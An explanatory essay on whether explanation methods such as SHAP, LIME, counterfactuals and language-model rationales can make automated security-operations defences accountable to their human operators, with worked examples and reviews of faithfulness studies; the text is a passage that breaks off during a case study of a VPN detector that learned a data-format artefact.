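# Can explanations make AI-driven cyber defence accountable to its human operators?

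## What automated cyber defences decide, and who answers for them

Automated cyber defences are software systems that monitor an organisation's computers, accounts and network traffic, flag possible attacks and, in some cases, act against them without waiting for a person. Many organisations run them through a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors for attacks and responds to them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 security staff for the training organisation SANS, found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow.

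Many researchers and vendors argue that these systems should explain their decisions, so that the people who run them can understand, trust and correct them. How much an explanation can achieve depends on what the systems decide, what harm their mistakes cause and who has to answer for the result.

### One alert, from detection to containment

In an invented case, a finance employee's account logs in at two in the morning from an internet address it has never used. Within an hour, it has copied 40 gigabytes of files to an outside storage service. A thief may have the employee's password, or the employee may be abroad, working late and backing up files before a deadline.

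A detector, a model or rule that labels activity as malicious or benign, registers that both events depart from the account's usual pattern. It raises an alert, a notice of a possible attack, which joins a long queue. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half of them uninvestigated.

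Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, triage alerts from the queue, quickly deciding whether to close each one or pass it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes on, linking the alert to other events and working out who is behind it. Tier 3 analysts hunt for attacks that no detector has flagged, examine affected machines in detail and refine the detection rules. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) use this three-tier division in their study of SOC staff, *Too Much to Trust?*. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds a fourth tier for the people who manage the centre and handle its regulatory duties.

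Analysts spend most of their time on a case collecting context, and only a small fraction on the judgement that closes it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe this in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a 14-month study of a university SOC in which two of the researchers worked as tier 1 analysts. An analyst there looks up an outside address in services that track malicious sites, searches the central logs for the internal machine that contacted it, matches that machine's temporary network address to a device, and matches the device to a person. Each lookup depends on the one before.

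To assess the login and transfer, the analyst would also want to know whether the employee is travelling and whether the finance department normally uses that storage service. If the answers suggest an attack, someone contains it by disabling the account or disconnecting the employee's laptop from the network, so that the intruder cannot take more files or move to other machines.

### The steps that AI now takes

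AI models now filter out security alerts that look benign and score the rest so that analysts see the most likely attacks first. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) review 87 core studies of such methods in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* and find that few include evidence from working SOCs.

Other products close alerts outright. Microsoft offers a triage agent that checks relevant alerts as they appear. It resolves those it classifies as false alarms, leaves other incidents open for an analyst, and attaches an explanation to every verdict. The version for emails that users report as phishing is generally available. The version for identity alerts, such as a warning that an attacker has entered an account by trying common passwords across many users, is still in preview.

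Software is also taking over investigation. Banstola and colleagues built a language-model agent that runs the chain of lookups by itself and drafts a report. Its tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. An analyst still decides how to close the case.

Automated defences act directly on accounts and devices when they contain an attack. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption combines signals from email, accounts and devices into a single incident, and can disable a user account or isolate a device while the attack is still under way. Other vendors sell similar tools. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that contains suspected account takeovers on its own. Adoption of automated response is partial so far. Swimlane's *A SOC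 Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, a vendor's reading of a SANS survey, puts automated incident response at 39%. Pressure to automate more is growing because attackers use AI too. In December, Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026) reported on new guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

### Why mistakes cost different amounts

A defence can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless event that it flags as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it does not flag. False positives dominate the daily work because real attacks are rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Suppose a model screens 10,000 such alerts, catches 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. It will almost certainly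 flag the one attack, together with about 100 harmless events. An analyst who opens one of the flagged alerts then has roughly a 1% chance of finding an attack.

The least harmful result of a false positive is wasted time. An analyst spends an hour on the login and transfer, phones the employee at a hotel and closes the case. One such hour matters little, but thousands wear analysts down and leave less time for the alerts that deserve attention, so minor errors lead to serious ones. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the usual example, the breach at the US retailer Target, where security products had raised alerts but staff missed them among the many others.

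A missed attack costs far more. Ndichu and colleagues cite an average of $4.88 million per data breach from IBM's 2024 report, and *CORTEX* cites IBM's 2025 average of 241 days to identify and contain one. These averages cover breaches of every kind, and the loss in a particular case depends on what the stolen files contain.

When the response is automated, a false positive also harms somebody outside the SOC. If the finance employee was only travelling and the defence disables their account, they miss the deadline. The harm is mostly reversible. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how staff re-enable an account or release a device from containment. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a locked-out employee in another time zone may have trouble reaching anyone who can fix it.

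Isolating a computer that controls a factory production line can halt the line, so a false positive is expensive. Leaving an intruder on that computer may be worse because, as Crowley notes, industrial systems can take days or weeks to recover, while office systems need hours. A threshold for isolation that suits a laptop may therefore be wrong for an industrial controller. Microsoft lets customers exclude particular accounts and devices from automatic containment but advises against it because exclusions weaken the protection.

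Microsoft also states that it keeps its confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, where confidence means precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. By that definition, at most about one containment in 100 hits an account or device that no attacker was using. The figure does not show how many attacks the system fails to contain, or how much harm a mistaken containment does. Somebody still has to decide how many wrongly locked-out employees are acceptable for each theft stopped, because that judgement cannot be derived from accuracy figures.

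### What it means to answer for a decision

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives the standard narrow definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, and the forum can question the actor and judge the answer. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a dismissal or just bad press. This definition is more useful here than everyday usage, in which "accountable" is often just praise for an organisation that behaves well.

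Bovens's definition of accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, since without that possibility the actor is only supplying information. Transparency is not enough under this definition, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. A cyber defence log that records every automated decision would not provide accountability in Bovens's sense if nobody had the job of reading it.

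Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but his scheme also applies to a company's defences at two levels. At the lower level, the tool answers to its operator, the person or team responsible for running the defence. The tool can supply reasons, and an analyst can question and overrule it. For example, Microsoft's triage agent lets analysts change a verdict and record why, and for email alerts they can turn the correction into a lesson for later cases. The fit is imperfect, however, because software cannot feel an obligation or fear a penalty. The operator's power to retune the tool, restrict it or switch it off takes the place of consequences. Calling a tool accountable is therefore shorthand for saying that somebody can examine and correct it.

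The actors at the upper level are people and organisations, and the definition applies to them in full. The analyst answers to a manager for closing the alert. The organisation answers to customers whose data is leaked, to regulators, and to people it wrongly blocks. Banstola and colleagues write that a human closes the case and bears responsibility for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information.

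Bovens also describes two difficulties common in large organisations. The first is "many hands", where an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. If the defence wrongly closes the alert about the login and transfer, the fault may lie with the vendor that trained the model, the engineer who configured it, the manager who let it close alerts unseen, or the analyst who had stopped checking. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, or each person for his or her own part, and Bovens considers the last morally fairest. The second difficulty is "many eyes", where one actor faces several forums that apply different standards. A manager may ask about speed and a regulator about legal duties, while the blocked employee wants to know why the account was disabled and who can restore it. The employee is the weakest of these forums because he or she can ask questions but often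 has no power to impose consequences.

### Understanding, trust, control and accountability

People who argue for explanations tend to promise understanding, trust, control and accountability together, but the four are separable. Understanding means knowing why the system produced its output. An analyst who understands an alert can say that the new address and the size of the transfer triggered it. Trust is a willingness to rely on the output. Control is the power to change what happens, for example by stopping or reversing the containment. Accountability is the relationship that Bovens defines. He counts it as only one form of control, because orders, budgets and laws also direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify it.

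Understanding, trust and accountability can each exist without the others. An analyst may understand an alert but distrust it because she knows that the finance team travels every quarter. She may also trust a detector with a good record without understanding how it works. A night-shift manager may be accountable for containments that took effect before he could review them. The analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied also accepted an agent's evidence more readily than its judgement. Over 108 cases, they kept at least part of the agent's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%.

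Swimlane's guide conflates trusting AI with seeing no significant shortcomings in it. It reports that 63% of respondents saw significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats, and concludes that only 37% trust AI. But people can rely on a tool for a narrow task despite seeing serious shortcomings in it, and those who report none may never have checked.

### The case for explanations

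The best argument for explanations is that a good explanation makes a verdict less work to check than to reproduce. An operator who receives bare verdicts can accept them all, which gives up any human check, or redo each investigation, which gives up the benefit of automation. Banstola and colleagues point out that automation defeats its purpose if verifying the output takes longer than doing the work by hand. For the login and transfer, an analyst who reads "new address, first use of this storage service, 40 gigabytes" knows which three facts to confirm.

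Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, several of whom work at the security company CrowdStrike, argue in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) that explainability "is not optional". They say analysts need explanations to cope with false positives, repair damage quickly and find out how something went wrong. *AgentSOC* (2026), which proposes a system that selects its own responses, treats explainability as necessary for avoiding accidental disruption. In a talk summarised in The AI Summit London's *Explainable AI* (2026), Francesco Leofante of Imperial College London extends the argument to outsiders, saying that for high-stakes decisions people need reasoning they can audit, validate and defend.

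For an explanation to make a defence accountable in this way, five conditions have to hold.

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the output. If the model reacted to the hour of the login and the explanation names the address, the analyst will check the wrong fact.
2. The operator reads it, with hundreds of other alerts waiting.
3. It improves the reader's judgement. The analyst should become more likely to accept the alert when it is right and more likely to reject it when it is wrong.
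4. The operator can still act. Reasons that arrive after the files have gone, or after a production line has stopped, come too late to prevent the harm.
5. Someone answers for the result: a person or organisation that must justify the decision to a forum, from a record good enough to question, and that may face consequences.

All five conditions must hold. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, they would all hold only about 59% of the time. An explanation that fails one condition can still be useful, though. One that arrives after the defence has disabled the account can help the employee get it back and help an investigator work out what went wrong.

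### Two objections

Critics fear that an explanation may persuade a reader without informing her, so that a wrong verdict does more damage with reasons attached than without them. Rastogi and colleagues warn that tier 1 analysts could place "blind faith" in an authoritative-looking explanation that they do not fully understand. Crowley sees a new kind of operational risk in confident, well-formatted output that nobody on the team has the expertise to challenge. Warning people may not be enough, since Raff and colleagues cite research in which training on the risks of AI failed to remove automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. On this view, the record would show that a human reviewed the login and transfer and approved the verdict, even though no real review took place.

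The other objection is that explanations that help an analyst can also help an intruder. A thief who learns that the size of the transfer and the unfamiliar address set off the alert can send the files in small batches, through a machine that the employee uses every day. The summary of Leofante's talk also says that exposing how a system processes its inputs reveals weaknesses that adversaries might exploit, but it lists this among the benefits because defenders can find and repair those weaknesses. Critics worry that attackers may find them first.

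## How an explanation of a security alert is produced

How much an explanation helps an analyst, or an intruder, depends on what it contains. Suppose the alert about the finance employee's login and file transfer arrives with a score of 0.90, and the defence has already disabled the account. The analyst may want to know why the model gave that score, what evidence shows that a thief rather than the employee was using the account, or why the system disabled the account instead of only raising an alert.

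Most explanation methods cover the detector's score, but analysts mostly need evidence of a theft. The score depends on the detector and the data it received, which may include none of the evidence available from sign-in logs, devices and the employee. The operator's choice of settings explains why the account was disabled.

### Confidence scores

A number is the simplest thing to attach to a verdict. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, describe a detector that produces one. They trained a neural network to sort groups of similar alerts into "important" and "irrelevant", using alerts collected over 60 days at the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology. The alerts came from Suricata, an intrusion detection system that compares network traffic with known attack patterns. The neural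 network's inputs include the ID number of the matched pattern, how often that pattern matches on an average day, and how similar the group is to other groups. A function called softmax converts its raw outputs into two positive numbers that add up to one, such as 0.90 for important and 0.10 for irrelevant.

The analyst can see from the score how strongly the model favours a label, but not why. The score is also easy to misread as the chance of an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Kalakoti and colleagues trained and tested their network on equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts. A score of 0.90 that is well calibrated for such a balanced set corresponds to only about an 8% chance that an alert is important in a live queue where irrelevant alerts outnumber important ones by 99 to 1. Developers can correct for this difference, but the analyst cannot tell from the score whether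 they did.

### Dividing the credit with SHAP

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the score. The dominant method is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

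To apply it to the finance login, assume that the detector uses only two signs, the unfamiliar address and the large transfer. These scores are invented:

| Signs present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar address alone | 0.30 |
| Large transfer alone | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The credit due to the address depends on when it enters the calculation. Added first, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.30, a gain of 0.25. Added after the transfer, it raises the score from 0.25 to 0.90, a gain of 0.65. The Shapley value is the average gain over every possible order:

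$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orders, so each gain has a weight of one half:

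- Address: ½ × (0.30 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.45
- Transfer: ½ × (0.25 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.40

The shares add up to 0.85, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values have this property while also giving absent inputs no credit and never reducing an input's credit when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. The analyst typically sees a bar chart that climbs from the starting score to the final one, with one bar for each input.

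A detector with thirty inputs has more than a billion possible input groups, so the software either estimates the average from a sample of groups or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other records and averages the results. This is simplest if the inputs are independent of one another, but in security data they seldom are. An employee who travels, for example, logs in from new addresses and at odd hours, and filling in one without the other can create a login that would never occur.

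Even exact SHAP values don't show how much of a score depends on two signs appearing together. Suppose the detector raises an alert at a score of 0.50 or more. The address alone adds 0.25 and the transfer alone adds 0.20, so neither is enough by itself. When both are present, the score rises by a further 0.40, which SHAP splits equally between them. An analyst who reads "address 0.45, transfer 0.40" could easily take them for two separate causes of similar weight. A different detector, which scored 0.50 for the address alone and 0.45 for the transfer alone, would produce the same attributions, but it would also raise an alert on the address alone, such as when an employee logged in from a new hotel.

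### Approximating the model with LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a slightly older method that explains a single output of any classifier by imitating the classifier near that case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by removing some of its features, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, using only a few features and giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The analyst sees those features and their weights in the formula. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a model with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

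The formula only has to match the classifier near the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier behaves irregularly even there, there may be no linear formula that matches it faithfully. They suggest measuring how poorly the formula fits and showing the user the result.

The weights depend on which cases count as "near" the alert. With the four invented scores, a formula fitted equally to all four combinations gives the address a weight of 0.45 and the transfer 0.40, the same as SHAP. A formula fitted only to the closest cases (the alert itself and the two copies that each lack one sign) gives 0.65 and 0.60. Both formulas describe the same detector and the same alert, but the larger weights measure how much the score falls when one sign is removed from this alert, while the smaller ones also take account of logins that look ordinary.

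Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested this sensitivity on artificial data for which they knew the correct features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region three of eight features determined the label. They ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region. It tended to select the features that separated the regions, even where other features determined the label. When they reduced the sampling distance to a tenth for one case, LIME selected the correct local features. The selection also varied between runs because LIME generates its copies of the case at random, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise. On criminal-risk data, however, Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same features every time. An operator can therefore run LIME repeatedly on the same alert to see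 whether the selected features change before relying on the explanation.

Some methods use a neural network's internal calculations instead of altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how strongly each feature affects the output along the way. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the real input with its response to a reference input. Kalakoti and colleagues applied both to the Tallinn alerts alongside SHAP and LIME. All four give the analyst a list of features with weights.

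### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 and all other facts had been the same. Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible, so software searches for the input closest to the original that produces a different result. The search doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal logic.

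For the finance login, the search finds two:

- If the account had used this address before, the score would have been 0.25 and there would have been no alert.
- If the transfer had been of ordinary size, the score would have been 0.30 and there would have been no alert.

Together, the counterfactuals show the analyst that the detector needed both signs to raise the alert, which the SHAP values did not show. They do not show how much each sign contributed. Someone also has to decide what counts as a small change, since there is no natural way to compare a familiar address with a smaller transfer. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the closest one alone.

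Counterfactuals can also help developers find out why a detector makes mistakes. Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, took harmless connections that their models had labelled as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with requests until it stops responding. They searched for the smallest change to each connection that would correct its label. The misclassified connections all lasted zero seconds and, on average, coincided with an unusually high number of connections to the same machine. Both are typical of a real flood, so the developers could understand the mistake and knew which features to examine.

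Researchers have more recently tried to turn counterfactuals into countermeasures. In *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025) object that feature attribution only ranks features, so analysts must spend time working out a defence. They use a diffusion model, which refines random noise into realistic data, to generate several counterfactuals for each attack record, and they cut the refining steps from 2,500 to 250 to save time. A decision tree then condenses the counterfactuals into rules that separate attacks from normal traffic by setting limits on particular values. An operator could use these rules as filters, but the limits trace the boundary that the detector has learned, so the filters are likely to repeat its mistakes.

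### Interpretable models and signature rules

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. An interpretable model needs no such method because people can read its rules. The oldest examples in security are signatures, which experts write by hand. A rule for the finance case might raise an alert whenever an account logs in from a new address and sends more than 10 gigabytes outside the company within an hour. The analyst sees the rule and the values that matched it, and can tell that the alert required both conditions, which a list of attributions does not show. A short decision tree offers the same kind of explanation, but an algorithm learns its conditions from data.

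Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, because explaining opaque ones tends to perpetuate bad practice. Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, but point out that complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets.

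*ExAI5G* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2026) gives some idea of how much performance may be lost by using a readable model. It compares models trained to distinguish normal traffic from eight types of attack on a 5G test network. The measure is macro-F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one score and counts rare types of traffic as heavily as common ones. A decision tree four levels deep scored 0.487, while a random forest, which combines many trees and is too large to read, scored 0.989. But a tree of that depth has at most 16 endpoints for nine types of traffic, so the gap shows the loss from using a very small tree. A somewhat larger one might still be readable.

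As a compromise, Sheikhi and colleagues trained a neural network, which scored 0.854, and then trained a small tree, called a surrogate model, to imitate it. The tree's 16 rules matched the network's decisions on 99.7% of test records. The network still makes the decision, and the rule that the analyst reads only approximates it, although the surrogate looks like an interpretable detector. The high average agreement is less reassuring for rare attacks, because the six rarest types together made up only 0.3% of the test records.

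In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) criticise papers that call opaque models with added explanations "interpretable". They also note that a simple model becomes unreadable if its designers replace feature names with numbers, which would leave analysts in a SOC with rules they cannot use, such as one about "feature 17".

### Written rationales

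SHAP and LIME are about a decade old, and many newer tools still use SHAP to calculate their numbers. The tools of 2025 and 2026 mainly add a language model that turns the numbers into prose. *Explingo* (2024) was an early system of this kind, based on the idea that some users prefer a narrative to a chart.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts pass on stolen money. SHAP calculates a contribution for each of 280 features. The software selects the ten features with the largest contributions and gives a language model the name, value, contribution and direction of each. The model then writes a narrative for the analyst who triages the alert, with instructions to tie every warning sign to a named feature. Experts rate the narratives from time to time. The narratives leave out the other 270 contributions, even though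 many small contributions can add up to a large one.

*NLLog* (2026) uses language more cautiously, rewriting system logs as short sentences and distributing the SHAP contributions among them. The analyst sees up to 15 sentences, each with an arrow showing the direction of its contribution and a number showing the weight. The sentences stay close to the original log entries, so the analyst can check them against the logs.

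Free prose carries more risk of unsupported claims. A narrative for the finance alert might read: "The score is high because the account used a new address and sent 40 gigabytes outside the company. This pattern suggests a stolen password." The first sentence restates the attributions, but the second comes from the language model's general knowledge, and nothing in the SHAP values supports it. *How good is my story?* (2024) distinguishes statements that a reader can check against the SHAP values from assumptions that the language model has added.

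Language models also get the checkable parts of an explanation wrong. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. The share of features that the narratives correctly described as counting for or against the person ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 86% of the errors, the narrative presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods.

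Their data do not include security alerts, but the same error would be damaging in triage. Suppose the detector lowered its score because the login came from the employee's usual laptop. That fact could help the analyst recognise a false positive, but a narrative that listed the laptop among the suspicious signs would mislead her.

The 5G system shows how instructions to a language model can cause errors. Sheikhi and colleagues told their models to describe a feature's value as "high" or "a key indicator" if it pushed the score up, and as "low" or "not a concern" if it pushed the score down. But a low value can also push the score up. Given the same harmless record, three models called a time of 519 seconds low and a fourth called it high. For an attack record, one model wrote that a value of 598,269 suggested "a high volume of connections", when the value was an identifier for a single connection.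 The automatic check compared the wording with the direction of each feature's contribution, so it could not catch mistakes about what a feature meant.

Developers can automate more of the checking. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the rank, direction and value of every feature from a draft, and the system compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. This would catch the mistake about the laptop. It would probably miss the misread identifier, whose value and direction were both correct. When a language model judges an alert by itself, there is no SHAP table to compare its reasons with, so it is harder to tell whether they describe what produced the verdict.

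### From the score to the evidence

An analyst may learn little from even a perfect attribution about whether an attack took place. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate eight explanation methods with a single log line, which records a failed login as the non-existent user "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. The methods differ in their mathematics, but all highlight some combination of the failed password, the odd username and the address, which the analyst can already read in the line. She needs to know which machine has that address, whether it tried other accounts, and whether any attempt succeeded. The SOC staff in Rastogi and colleagues' study strongly preferred this kind of context to a bare result.

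An attribution can include only features the model received. Kalakoti and colleagues removed the alert text, the time and the network addresses before training, so no method could include them in an explanation. That may not matter when analysts first assess an alert. When asked which features determine whether an alert is significant, the Tallinn analysts chose five that the model did have, such as how often the pattern matches and how similar the alert is to others. Attribution can therefore help with triage, but an investigation has to establish what happened. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between features and predictions, and cannot prove that anyone acted with malicious intent.

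An AI agent that queries logs can get closer to the evidence, because it can look up facts that the detector lacked. If the software records each query and its result, the analyst has an evidence trail. For the finance login, an invented trail might look like this:

| Source | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation service | Reports about the address | None |
| Sign-in log | Changes to the account, past 24 hours | New phone registered for login approval at 01:52 |
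| Network log | Other finance staff using the storage service, past 90 days | None |
| Travel calendar | Employee's location | Head office |

The new phone, registered eight minutes before the login, is much stronger evidence of theft than the size of the transfer. The analyst can also ask the employee about it. Unlike a written rationale, each row records an operation the software carried out, and the analyst can rerun the query.

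The analyst still has to read the trail critically, because it lists only what the agent looked up and she has to notice what the agent did not check. If the agent had searched only the hour after the login, it would have missed the phone. "None" can mean that nothing happened or that the log was incomplete, so a useful trail also records the period searched and any query that failed. The trail does not show how the agent weighed the clean reputation of the address against the new phone, so the analyst has to rely on the agent's written rationale or her own judgement for that.

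### Explaining the action

The score and the evidence do not by themselves explain why the system disabled the account. Suppose the operator has set the system to disable any account that scores 0.85 or more while files are leaving the network, unless the account is on a list of exceptions. An explanation of the action has to give that rule, the score, the result of the check against the list, and the name of whoever approved the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the same login would have raised an alert and left the account open, although the SHAP values would still have been 0.45 and 0.40.

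## Whether the explanation describes the model correctly

Researchers have no record of why a neural network produced a given output, so they test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly, mostly by changing the inputs and measuring how the model's score changes. Several popular methods do badly on these tests when they explain single cases. Explanations have been more successful at showing developers that a detector had learned to recognise quirks of its training data instead of attacks.

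### Testing an explanation

In the most common test, researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. The detector in the invented finance case gave the login and transfer a score of 0.90. Suppose an explanation ranks the unfamiliar address first. Replacing it with a familiar one lowers the score to 0.25, which supports the explanation. An explanation that ranked the hour of the login first would fail the test, however sensible it sounded, because the detector does not use the hour and changing it would leave the score at 0.90.

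Testing an explanation by deleting the features it names can also give the wrong answer. An input with features missing may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The score can also stay high when the explanation is correct. For example, if either of two signs is enough for an alert, deleting one leaves the other to trigger it.

For a surrogate model, such as the 16-rule tree that imitated the 5G detector, researchers measure fidelity, which is how closely its decisions match the original's. High fidelity means that the two models agree on the test data, but they may reach their decisions in different ways.

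Researchers can test an explanation method by replacing the model's learned parameters with random numbers and explaining the same input again. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot have depended on what the model had learned. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* that some methods fail this test.

An explanation method should be stable and complete as well as faithful. It is stable if it gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input, which researchers usually measure as the share of top features that reappear. It is complete if it produces a usable explanation for every input. Neither property guarantees faithfulness, since a method could name the same wrong feature every time. But an analyst who gets a different list of features on each run has little reason to believe any of them.

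### How the common methods perform

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of explanation methods on security models in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They rebuilt four neural-network systems from earlier research and applied six explanation methods to each. Two of the systems detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through the network, use the network's internal calculations. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security, use only the changes in output when inputs are altered.

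These are the averages over the four systems:

| Method | Uses the network's internals | Score remaining as top features are deleted (lower is better) | Overlap of top features between runs (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.289 |
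| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.279 |

SHAP, now the dominant method, came last on both measures. The overlap between runs was lowest for the detector that reads the raw code of Android apps, where a single app can have 520,000 features. For that detector, less than 1% of SHAP's top 50 features reappeared from one run to the next.

Some of this instability comes from the settings. Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME with only 500 altered copies of each input, and more copies might have made its explanations more stable. They also used the version of SHAP that estimates its values from random samples. Versions that calculate exact values for decision trees do not vary in this way.

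The methods that rely on altered inputs were also incomplete. For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero. These methods work only if the detector gives some of the altered copies the opposite label, and removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% of copies with the opposite label could be enough, but only 31% of the harmless apps in that dataset reached 5%. This matters most after a missed attack, because the detector has labelled the attack harmless and an investigator who asks why may get no explanation.

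Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP for security work. In 2025, Kalakoti and colleagues favoured DeepLIFT after tests on the Tallinn alerts. All three methods use the network's internals. An organisation that buys a detector usually cannot see these, so it depends on the vendor to run the more faithful methods.

Explanation methods also contradict one another. Nadeem and colleagues trained a detector on CTU-13, a public dataset of network connections that includes traffic from machines infected with real malware. They explained 140 of its decisions with both SHAP and LIME and measured a 25.5% disagreement rate between the two methods' top three features. For one false positive, SHAP gave the most weight to the state of the connection, while LIME gave it almost none. The methods measure different things, so a disagreement does not prove that either is wrong, but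 the analyst has to decide which list to act on.

An expert's opinion of which list looks right doesn't establish whether it describes the model correctly. Bhusal and colleagues applied seven explanation methods to a sequence of ten server-log events that a neural network had flagged as abnormal. Three methods ranked the arrival of a block of data as the most important event, while others counted it as evidence against an anomaly. A security expert with more than ten years' experience thought that this event should not have been chosen. Another expert, shown explanations for a detector of malicious PDFs, would have used only the methods that ranked the positions of images highest.

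Choosing explanations by whether they look right to experts is risky. Experts judge them by what they know about attacks, but a faithful explanation has to describe what the model learned, which may be different. If a detector relies on an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation will look wrong to an expert, who may then reject the explanation that exposed the fault.

### Detectors that learned the wrong thing

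The best evidence for explanations comes from cases of this kind. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a surrogate decision tree for a whole detector. It trains a series of trees on samples of the detector's decisions, adding examples of the cases each tree gets wrong, and keeps the tree that best matches the detector. It then cuts that tree down to the few branches that handle the most cases. TRUSTEE repeats this process several times and selects the tree that agrees best with the others, so the result depends less on one random sample.

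One test of TRUSTEE used a published neural network that distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, from ordinary traffic. The network took the first 784 bytes of each traffic recording as input, and its developers had reported nearly perfect results. TRUSTEE produced a decision tree with three decision points that gave the same answer as the network on every test case. All three decision points used bytes near the start of the recording that were unrelated to whether the traffic used a VPN.

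This happened because the researchers had received the data in two formats. Recordings of ordinary traffic included an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information at the start of a packet, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. The same byte position therefore held a protocol number in those VPN recordings and part of a machine's hardware address in ordinary traffic, and the network had learned to recognise this difference in format.

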